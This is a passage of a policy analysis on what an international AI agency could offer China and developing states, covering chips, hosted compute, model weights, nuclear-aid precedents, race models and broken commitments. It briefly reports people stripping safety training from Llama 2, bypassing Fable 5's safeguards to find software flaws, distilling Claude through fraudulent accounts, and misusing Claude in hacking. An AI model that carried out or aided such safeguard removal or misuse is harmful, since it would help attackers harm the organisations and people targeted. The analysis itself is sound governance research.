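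| EUV and other equipment China cannot make | High for chipmakers | Very high | Until about 2030, or later if the Chinese prototype disappoints |

The United States therefore has something to trade, but finished chips make up less of it than either side of the American debate tends to assume. Mallaby's proposal to scrap the controls would offer Beijing a lot that it would not use. McGuire's view that China depends on American computing fits China's laboratories well, but he may overestimate how readily Beijing would make concessions to help them. Beijing has left 600,000 chips in storage, which shows that it will accept slower progress in AI for the sake of independence.

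Beijing could quickly reverse its decision to hold back the H200s in Hong Kong. They can partly replace rented chips, so the November rule makes them more valuable to China than they were when Beijing held them back. Releasing them in bulk after the February deadline would show that the state values finished chips more than its behaviour in 2026 suggested, and that a threat to withdraw the licences would put pressure on it. Keeping them in storage while Moonshot's releases slow down would show that even clear harm to China's best laboratories is not enough to change Beijing's mind. If Moonshot keeps releasing comparable models every six months without its overseas computing, rented access was worth less than the company feared.

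The value of a memory licence depends largely on how much Huawei can produce once its stockpile of foreign memory runs out. If output fell towards Epoch AI's 1 percent, the licence would be one of the most valuable things Washington could offer. If Huawei kept increasing output with Chinese memory, the licence would lose most of its value well before 2030.

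## Which offers would spread dangerous capability

Beijing probably values chipmaking machines more than any other form of relief, and they would also be among the hardest to take back if it broke an agreement. Valuable offers are often dangerous, because a computer that reads X-rays for a hospital can also run a model that looks for flaws in a bank's software. The danger also depends heavily on the form of the offer. An engineer in Nairobi gets much the same service from remote access to a chip in Ireland as from a chip in her own building, but smugglers can steal or buy only the chip in Nairobi.

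An offer spreads dangerous capability if it helps someone train a frontier model outside the agency's rules, or use a strong model to do serious harm. Dennis and colleagues mention intrusive surveillance and biological weapons among the possible harms. They add that a cross-border disaster might hurt poorer countries most, because they have fewer resources to respond. Developing states therefore have their own reasons to want the agency to be careful about what it offers.

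### How each offer could leak

A chip works for whoever has it. The buyer can resell it or rent it out, and the seller may never know. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia, and Singapore's government did not know whether they had stayed there. An agency's members could stop future sales to a state that allowed this, but the missing chips would keep working for years. Delivering chips in small batches and counting them regularly limits the loss. Built-in location checks or a remote shut-off would help more if they were reliable.

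Chipmaking machines pose a similar risk for longer, because each can produce chips for a decade or more. A supplier can make them harder to use by refusing to service them, but engineers can often keep a machine running for a while without help.

Hosted computing is much easier to control, because the operator can cap a customer's use as well as cut it off. If a sponsor gave a university 500,000 chip-hours a year, the university would get about 7 × 10²³ operations at the chip speed assumed in the inspection example, or 7 percent of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. It could not train a frontier model with that allowance, even if it lied to the sponsor about its plans. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also classify customers' jobs to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A cap is less effective against other misuse, because running an existing model to attack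 computer networks takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

Model access lets the owner watch users and cut them off, but some harm happens before the owner notices. In September 2025 hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts after it discovered the campaign.

A user can also copy much of a model's skill without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to a very large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work. The owner therefore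 has to look for patterns across many accounts.

Distillation reproduces only part of a model, and the copier still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it. But it clearly helps, because better American defences against it delayed Z.AI's flagship model. An agency that opened accounts for thousands of ministries, universities and start-ups would make copiers harder to detect. Cheap accounts for poor countries would add to the problem, because people could resell the access elsewhere.

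Model weights are the riskiest thing to share, because the owner cannot recall or monitor a copy and users can remove its safety training. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, made by the American company Meta, using one graphics processor and less than $200. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 computers in 130 countries were running open-weight models and could be reached from the internet. No AI company could have switched off these models. Some of the computers carried instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits. Careless hobbyists and businesses probably owned most of the machines, and the finding does not show how much damage criminals did with them.

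The added danger depends on what people can already download. An agency that gives a model's weights to a health ministry adds almost no risk if a similar model is free online. Sharing a frontier model whose weights are not public would be far more dangerous, especially if the model were very good at finding software flaws.

A sponsor cannot take back training in machine learning, and a graduate may work for a hospital, an army or a foreign laboratory. Many graduates move to rich countries. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. The departures are a loss for India but hardly a proliferation problem, and most of what a course teaches is in public textbooks. The main exception is unpublished knowledge of how to manage very large training runs, which few engineers outside the leading companies have.

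Aid for one purpose can free a government's own money for another. If a donor pays $20 million for hospital computers that a government had already budgeted for, the government can spend its $20 million on something else, including its army. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 640 advanced chips if someone were willing to sell them. Donors can reduce this risk by paying for things the government would not have bought, or by paying households directly.

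| Offer | Who could misuse it | Can the giver withdraw it? | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | The recipient's army or laboratories, or anyone who buys or rents the chips | Future deliveries only | Small batches, regular counts, penalties for resale |
| Chipmaking equipment | A state that wants chips outside the agency's rules | Servicing and spare parts only | Offer it last, if at all |
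| Hosted computing | Customers who use false names or disguise their jobs | Yes, at once | Identity checks and a cap on chip-hours |
| Model access | Criminals, spies and developers who copy the model | Yes, but not the answers it has already given | Monitoring across accounts, limits on heavy use |
| Model weights | Anyone who gets a copy | No | Share only models that would be safe without their built-in limits |
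| Training | The trainee's later employers | No | Teach testing, regulation and practical uses |
| Money | The recipient government | Later payments only | Pay for agreed projects, or pay households |

### Different dangers from China and from developing states

If the recipient is China, the government itself is the most likely to misuse what it receives. The United States would have to assume that the army might use any chip sold for civilian purposes, because no Chinese company could refuse the army. Researchers linked to the army have already built a military chatbot on a Llama model, according to news reports in 2024, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Safeguards that rely on China to police its own institutions would therefore do little, and the provider needs either inspectors or the power to cut off supply.

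The danger also depends on how much an offer adds to what China already has. Courses and cash would add little, since China has excellent engineers and plenty of money. The weights of the best American model would give China the whole American lead in one transfer. Hosted computing could also help a Chinese laboratory train a frontier model, but the operator could end that help by closing the account.

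Few developing states could build a dangerous model. Misuse is more likely to come from traders who resell chips, criminals who gain access to a ministry's account, and foreign laboratories that rent local machines. A government could still use AI to track its opponents, and an agency concerned with frontier models might have no rule against that. Donors who object would have to set their own conditions. They would also have to consider that a data centre may outlast the government that accepted it, particularly in a country prone to coups.

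The same offer can therefore need opposite safeguards in different countries. Training customs officers to recognise restricted chips is among the most useful things a sponsor could do in Malaysia or Kenya, where the state probably wants to stop smugglers but lacks the staff. Chinese officials already know what the chips look like, and some smuggled chips go to companies that the state wants to succeed.

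### When goods given to one reach the other

Chips offered to developing states can end up in China. Suppose twenty countries each receive 5,000 chips and traders divert 500 from each. A buyer who combined those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Inspectors who checked one country at a time might treat each loss as minor. Hosted computing would prevent most of this diversion, but a Chinese laboratory could still pose as a local start-up and rent the machines.

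Policy towards China also affects how tempting it is for traders in poor countries to resell advanced chips there. Tighter controls on China tend to raise the unofficial price of chips in the country, which makes smuggling more profitable. Relaxing the controls would lower that price and make life easier for customs officers elsewhere, but only because China could then get openly what smugglers would otherwise bring it. A state that wants to keep chips from China therefore has to spend more on protecting those it gives to others.

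Capability can also spread from China. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so if Washington gave them access to more computing power, they could use it to train stronger models that anyone, including criminals, could download for free. If Washington made a large chip deal without limits on publication, it would be supplying open-weight models to the world through China, whether or not it shared its own.

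### What nuclear aid did

Nuclear diplomacy provides decades of evidence on whether peaceful help spreads dangerous capability. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help widely considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann also found links between civilian help and the Indian and Pakistani weapons programmes. He concluded that suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help.

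Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier studies had left out. Using data on IAEA projects since 1972, they found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining, enriching and reprocessing nuclear material. Fuel-cycle aid is technically close to weapons work, so the finding provides little evidence against projects such as radiotherapy or crop breeding.

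Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon challenged Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research links proliferation to a narrower group of transfers: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

Hymans (2011) argued that civilian nuclear help may often hold back a developing country's weapons work. Foreign contacts can strengthen scientists whose priorities lie outside weapons, and can make it easier for scientists to leave for jobs abroad. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which considered nuclear weapons but never built any. A single case is not enough to establish a general rule, but it shows that training can weaken a weapons programme by helping its staff to leave.

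A later statistical study, Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found no clear link between having nuclear power and starting a weapons programme. It used about 6,200 observations, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for those without. Most of that difference disappeared once he allowed for wealth and industrial capacity.

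Miller's percentages imply only about 15 programme starts in the whole dataset, so one doubtful case can change the answer. Iran is doubtful because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the evidence for the second difference was much weaker, even before he adjusted for wealth and industry. Miller also found that, since 1954, four of the nine states that sought weapons while they had an energy programme acquired them, as did three of the eight that had none.

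He does not deny that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects offset this. An energy programme gives foreign intelligence services more to watch, because it has visible sites and buys regularly from abroad. It also gives suppliers more to withhold. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

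Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his later data signed a nuclear power agreement but never began building a reactor. Miller counted power reactors and left out research reactors and training. A government may also seek foreign help because it already wants a bomb, in which case the help is partly a result of that ambition. Miller tried to reduce this problem by measuring energy programmes a year before weapons programmes, but a government can plan more than a year ahead.

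For AI, the most useful lesson is probably that the type of help matters more than the amount. Teaching engineers to manage very large training runs resembles help with enrichment, while providing a tool that reads chest scans resembles providing a radiotherapy machine. Hosted computing also has the two features that Miller thinks restrained nuclear customers. The provider can see much of what the customer does. It can also cut off the service, much as a reactor eventually stops without foreign fuel, whereas a country that owns its chips needs only electricity to keep running them.

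The comparison is weaker in other ways. Nuclear studies are about whether governments sought bombs, but criminals and small groups could also do serious harm with AI. Turning a reactor programme into a weapon takes years, during which inspectors may notice, whereas a stolen model can be used the same day. Miller also cites research suggesting that competition among nuclear suppliers leads them to relax their export standards. The sponsors now trying to win over developing states with chips and models could easily relax theirs too.

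### When helping a laggard makes a race more dangerous

An offer can increase danger even if nobody steals or abuses what is offered, because it may bring a rival close enough to the leader to change how both behave. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled this problem mathematically in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it as combining the security fears of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races.

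Two states in the model compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a level of knowledge from one to three, can see the other's level, and may rise a level by luck in any round. A state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level three has mastered the technology and wins safely.

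In the model, each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and *e* if its rival wins the race, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity. A higher *e* means that a state considers its rival's victory worse, though never as bad as a disaster.

One case uses settings from the paper. Enmity is 0.3. The leader starts at level two and the laggard at level one, and each state has a 25 percent chance of rising a level in each round. A state at level two that deploys the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 45 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. Any state that deploys the strongest version it can build has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. The states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon.

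- **While the laggard trails, both wait.** The leader may soon master the technology, and the only version the laggard can build is too risky. The chance that the laggard draws level before the leader reaches level three is 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.43.
- **Once they are level, both deploy the weaker version.** Each fears that the other will win first. The first attempt in a round carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Half the time a second attempt follows, which adds 2.5 points and brings the risk to 7.5 percent a round. The chance of another such round is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.14, so the total risk is 7.5 ÷ (1 − 0.14) = 8.7 percent.
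- **From the starting position, the risk is lower.** It is 0.43 × 8.7 = 3.7 percent, because the laggard may never catch up. If the leader gave the laggard enough technology to draw level at once, the risk of disaster would more than double.

Different settings reverse the result. Suppose losing is 90 percent as bad as a disaster and each state has only a 1 percent chance of rising a level in each round. A laggard's attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of winning. A state at level two can deploy the weaker version with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of winning. The laggard now gambles because it expects to lose if it waits. The risk of disaster is about 41 percent while it trails and 7 percent once it catches up, so in this case the leader would make both states safer by helping it catch up.

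China and the United States could fit the second case. China is only months behind, and each government seems to dread the other's victory. If so, the common objection that sharing technology with China would intensify the race is much weaker. But the answer depends heavily on the enmity between the two governments, which nobody can measure. The model also leaves out the cost of research and the possibility that the side that is behind gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general argument for narrowing or widening gaps, and think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy the most dangerous technology.

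The result is more worrying for countries further back. A state with no chance of winning has little reason to take risks, but it may become more reckless as help brings it close to the leaders. This hardly applies to Zambia or Laos, but it could apply to a rich state that already has some frontier ambitions, such as the United Arab Emirates, if a sponsor gave it very large amounts of computing power.

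Experimental evidence supports part of the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their decisions. Volunteers playing a game are in a very different position from a cabinet, but the result suggests that people can behave unsafely without misjudging the danger.

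What states know about the gap between them can matter as well as its size. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close may compete more dangerously. Equal inspection transfers no technology, but it could still make competition more dangerous if Chinese inspectors learned that American laboratories were only slightly ahead, or American inspectors learned that China had almost caught up.

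A leading state can also share technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader passes on some discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous ones. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, and neither wastes money on duplicate research. When the gains from winning are large, the bargain can work only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind cannot threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to share with it, while one that is almost level may prefer to keep racing. China might be in the middle range. Most developing states are much too far behind for this bargain and would have to offer something else, such as votes or enforcement against smugglers.

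### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

A leading country may be able to help a rival avoid accidents without making it stronger. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code from higher command. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt similar ones. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, though the speech was probably only one reason.

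Locks were unusually good to share because they reduced the chance that a rogue officer or a thief could start a war, and they did not make a bomb more powerful. Washington could also describe the principle while keeping the designs secret. In the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration decided against sharing lock technology with China, partly because it feared that the details would reveal too much about American weapons.

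Few AI techniques separate safety from capability so neatly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score well. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. If a leader in AI had shared the method with a rival for the sake of safety, it would have given away one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT.

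Sharing only techniques that add far more safety than capability, in line with the Carnegie Endowment's suggestion, would at least rule out gifts of this kind. But that test is hard to apply in advance, because researchers lack a common measure of safety and a technique's commercial value may not be clear until thousands of people have tried it.

A technique that adds no capability can still make disaster more likely if it makes a government more willing to take risks. In the first worked case, both states avoided the strongest version because it had a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a shared technique cut that chance to 15 percent, both states would find the strongest version worth using, and the total risk of disaster would rise from 3.7 percent to about 16 percent. When enmity is high, states may already be using the strongest version, in which case making it safer usually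 helps.

Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or make weaker systems safer so that governments choose them instead. This advice is hard to follow in AI, where companies are already deploying their strongest models. The lesson from the high-enmity case probably fits models in wide use better, so even a modest safety improvement to them is worth sharing. But a small improvement may do more harm than good in a system that both governments still hesitate to use, such as fully autonomous weapons.

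The safest offers are methods that protect people without making AI models more capable, such as tests for dangerous knowledge, ways to detect intruders, and procedures for reporting accidents. If Chinese laboratories guarded their model weights better, for example, terrorists would find it harder to steal them. But American intelligence services would also find it harder to see what those laboratories were building, so the United States would want some form of inspection in return.

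## Whether the promises can be believed

If the United States taught Chinese laboratories to guard their model weights and China then turned inspectors away, Washington could not take back what it had taught. Washington could also break the deal, by learning what it wanted from China's data centres and then giving nothing in return. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one will later have a reason to break it, and no court can force a government to keep its promise.

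Neither side fully kept a 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. The oil shipments stopped, the reactors were never finished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

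Washington and Beijing each have more recent reasons to doubt the other's promises. In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought less than 60 percent of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion, though the pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Washington has changed its rules on particular chips several times since spring 2025.

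A promise is easier to believe when the other side can punish a breach. China can restrict rare earth exports or resume a training run, but a developing state has much less to retaliate with. If Zambia passed an AI law, admitted inspectors and never received its chips, it could leave the agency, but its departure would hardly hurt the members that broke their promise.

### The price of being able to withdraw

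Offers that the giver can take back, such as hosted computing or model access, are safer for the giver but worth less to the receiver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry gains 4 points a year from a foreign AI service over five years. If the giver ends the service early, the ministry loses 10 points rebuilding its systems around a replacement. The table shows what the offer is worth given a fixed chance of withdrawal at the end of each of the first four years.

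| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Expected gain from the service | Expected cost of rebuilding | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 percent | 13.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 40 percent | 9.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| 50 percent | 7.8 | 9.4 | −1.6 |

At 20 percent, the ministry would be better off with a gift of chips worth only 9 points that nobody could take back, and at 50 percent it would be better off refusing the service. The joining condition doesn't account for this because it assigns a broken promise a value of zero, when the value can be negative.

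Requiring the giver to warn the ministry a year before cutting off service would make rebuilding cheaper, and patients would notice less. But it would also give a weapons maker another year of service. A sensible contract would therefore let the owner close a single account at once for misuse, but require long notice before it cut off a whole country.

### Chips with location checks or remote shut-off

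Chips in the buyer's own building avoid the ministry's problem, unless the seller can switch them off. Engineers have proposed chips that need a new digital licence every few months and slow down or stop without one. Such chips would be much safer to export, but the buyer would depend on continued renewals, as with a subscription. A location check is milder because it only reports where the chip is, though the seller could still use the report to decide whom to refuse in future sales.

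Chinese officials have treated both features as threats. After China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, partly because hackers could exploit them. His denial did not end the suspicion, and it is hard to see what would. An H200 contains 80 billion transistors and runs software that its maker can update, so even if inspectors confirm that an agreed feature is present, they can hardly prove that the chip has no hidden ones.

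Washington, Beijing and the agency could share the power to renew the chips' licences, with any two able to renew them. The United States could not shut down Chinese chips on its own, and China could not keep them running after a breach unless the agency agreed. This would remove much of the dilemma if the lock worked. But both governments would have to trust the lock, and neither is likely to do so soon. Washington would worry that Chinese engineers could remove it from chips in their possession, and Beijing would worry that American designers had hidden a second one.

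### What happened to the 2015 agreement with Iran

The closest precedent for economic relief in return for inspection is the nuclear agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The text published by the German Federal Foreign Office describes a "step-by-step approach" with reciprocal commitments.

Iran took the largest early steps. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, put about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage, and filled a reactor's core with concrete. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* records that the first round of sanctions relief came on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA verified Iran's first set of commitments. A second round was due in October 2023.

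The European Union lifted its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions on Iran (Council of the EU, *Iran's nuclear agreement*). The United States only suspended its penalties on foreign companies that dealt with Iran, and kept most of its ban on American trade with the country. Iran's oil exports recovered quickly, but large banks still feared American fines. Iran Air ordered 180 jets from Airbus and Boeing in 2016 and had received three when the United States withdrew from the agreement. So even if a government keeps its promise, the other country may gain less than it expected, because private companies decide whether to do the business that the government has permitted.

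Inspectors in Iran measured stocks of uranium and heavy water, counted centrifuges and could ask to visit undeclared sites. In March 2018 the head of the IAEA said they had had access to every place they needed to visit. The IAEA (2018) put the cost of this extra monitoring at €9.2 million a year, and more than half of it had to come from voluntary contributions. The findings in the agency's May 2018 report were all within the JCPOA's limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*.

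| Item | Limit | Finding in May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg | 123.9 kg |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent | 3.67 percent |
| Stock of heavy water | 130 tonnes | 120.3 tonnes |
| Basic centrifuges at the Natanz plant | 5,060 | No more than 5,060 |

The agreement's reversal clause, known as "snapback", guarded against cheating by Iran. Any participant could tell the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the relief in place. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, one of them could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

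Iran had no comparable protection. If sanctions returned, the text allowed Iran to stop meeting its own obligations, but Iran could not make anyone lift the sanctions again.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The next day the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said Iran was keeping its commitments, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, including the expiry dates of its limits and the absence of limits on missiles, and good inspection reports could not resolve those objections. American sanctions returned within six months, and most large European companies left Iran. European governments set up a payment company to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction.

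Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the reversal clause of the agreement it had left (Just Security, 2020). Most other Council members said it had lost the right to do so.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran refused to let inspectors back into them. Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* notes that this left the location and state of Iran's nuclear material uncertain. The three European participants wanted Iran to account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Soufan Center (2025), and in August they triggered the clause that restores UN sanctions. Russia and China sought a six-month delay but did not get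 enough votes, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. In response, Iran planned to suspend its deal with the IAEA (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The clause had restored the sanctions as its designers intended, but it could not restore inspections.

### How China differs from Iran

China was a party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, so its diplomats saw at first hand that a new American president can withdraw from an agreement even when inspectors have found no violations. They would be right to fear the same of a chip deal, though Iran is a poor guide in other respects.

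China is in a much stronger position than Iran was. The United States lost little trade when it left the Iran nuclear agreement, but if it left an agreement with China it could lose minerals, export sales and its inspectors' access to Chinese data centres. A US president who disliked the terms would still have reasons to stay. Equal inspection would strengthen those reasons, because ending the agreement would leave each side unable to inspect the other.

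Relief would also be harder to reverse than it was with Iran. Iran received mainly permission to trade, which Washington could end on a date it chose. A snapback clause could stop further shipments of chips or machines, but it could not undo deliveries already made.

The duties matter as much as the relief. Iran had some protection because it could restart its centrifuges when the relief stopped. China would have similar protection if it had only paused a training run, but less if it had destroyed equipment, and it could never take back secrets that inspectors had learned. Beijing should therefore prefer duties it can suspend quickly, and Washington should expect it to ask for them.

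Finally, AI advances faster than nuclear technology. Iran's sanctions relief lasted 28 months. If a Chinese laboratory held back for that long while an American one secretly continued, it could fall several generations of models behind, and restarting would not recover the lost time. It is also harder to tell what a chip is computing than to weigh uranium, so an early AI agency could not promise reports as confident as the IAEA's on Iran.

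### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

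Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

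On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, nineteen days after the order. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule had briefly covered model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it.

Foreign users could reasonably conclude that good conduct did little to protect their access. They had broken no rule and the company wanted to keep serving them, yet they lost access without notice, and some American organisations got one of the models back before they did. A technology industry source told Axios that "Global customers will have a harder time committing to purchasing US-made AI" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

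Governments drew similar conclusions. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, describe the suspension as a warning to both India and Europe about relying on foreign providers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control. Many of those projects must predate the June order, so the count shows how widespread the worry is but not how much the order added to it.

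Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. He recalls that the US government later published much more about its intelligence work and adopted new safeguards, but Europeans remained distrustful. If the same happens with AI, confidence will not return to its earlier level even though the two models were restored after nineteen days.

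A less alarming reading is also possible. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that the short-term harm to Europe was modest, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available, open-weight models were only months behind, and European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. It also suggested that Washington might have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and used export controls as the most convenient tool. If so, the order is weak evidence of American intentions towards foreigners, though it still demonstrates American power by showing that Washington holds the "kill switch".

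Washington may well use export controls this way again. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said they could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Ministries and hospitals abroad would then be exposed to disputes between the American government and American companies. Nineteen days is about 5 percent of a year. A school could wait that long for its tutoring software, but a bank under attack could not.

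### Pledges and deliveries

Developing states have more often been let down over money, and climate finance is the best-documented case. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide or raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries' climate projects. By the OECD's count they reached $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. They met the target two years late, and about 69 percent of the public finance in 2022 was loans. A government that had expected grants would consider the promise partly kept at best.

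The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, shows how much can depend on one donor. The United States pledged $3 billion in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when President Obama left office in January 2017. Trump stopped the payments. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more that December. Trump cancelled the unpaid $4 billion in early 2025, and the United States left the fund in January 2026, having paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it promised. Most other donors came much closer to paying in full, and the fund kept operating.

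Even when a promise is funded, the goods may not arrive. COVAX, the international scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. It had relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India held back exports for much of 2021 to vaccinate its own people. The most advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, and governments could just as easily put their own needs first.

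The general record of aid is no better. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, and they expect recipients to be sceptical of new promises about AI. Companies' promises have also proved unreliable. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would commit to donating part of any enormous future profits before earning them, when the promise costs little. OpenAI similarly capped investors' returns, with the excess going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring, although the nonprofit kept a large shareholding.

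A developing state that estimated p, the chance of delivery, from the American record at the climate fund would get one third. The invented state in the first worked example would still join, because it needed only about 0.23. But that state did not yet depend on the benefit. A country that already relies on a service has more to lose, as Dennis and colleagues warn, and a provider could threaten to cut it off unless the country adopted certain policies. A ministry should therefore be more cautious about a free service for its hospitals than about a free course for its engineers, who will keep what they have learned even if the donor withdraws.

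### Remedies

No remedy makes a promise certain, and most suit either China or developing states much better than both.

| Remedy | For China | For developing states |
|---|---|---|
| Small simultaneous steps | Useful, because both sides have something to hold back | Of little use, because they have few steps to trade |
| Legislation | Valuable, but Congress is unlikely to agree | Some help with money |
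| A third party holding money or chips | Limited | Useful, especially for money |
| Several suppliers | Seldom available | Useful |
| Agency-run computing on neutral ground | Unsuitable for secret work | Very useful |

Washington and Beijing have already traded small, reversible steps. In November 2025 each suspended some new export restrictions for a year, China on rare earths and the United States on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each could have restored its rules if the other did. Safety duties are harder to exchange this way because information can't be taken back once it is disclosed. If China declared all its data centres, Washington could keep the list and still cancel the relief it had given in return.

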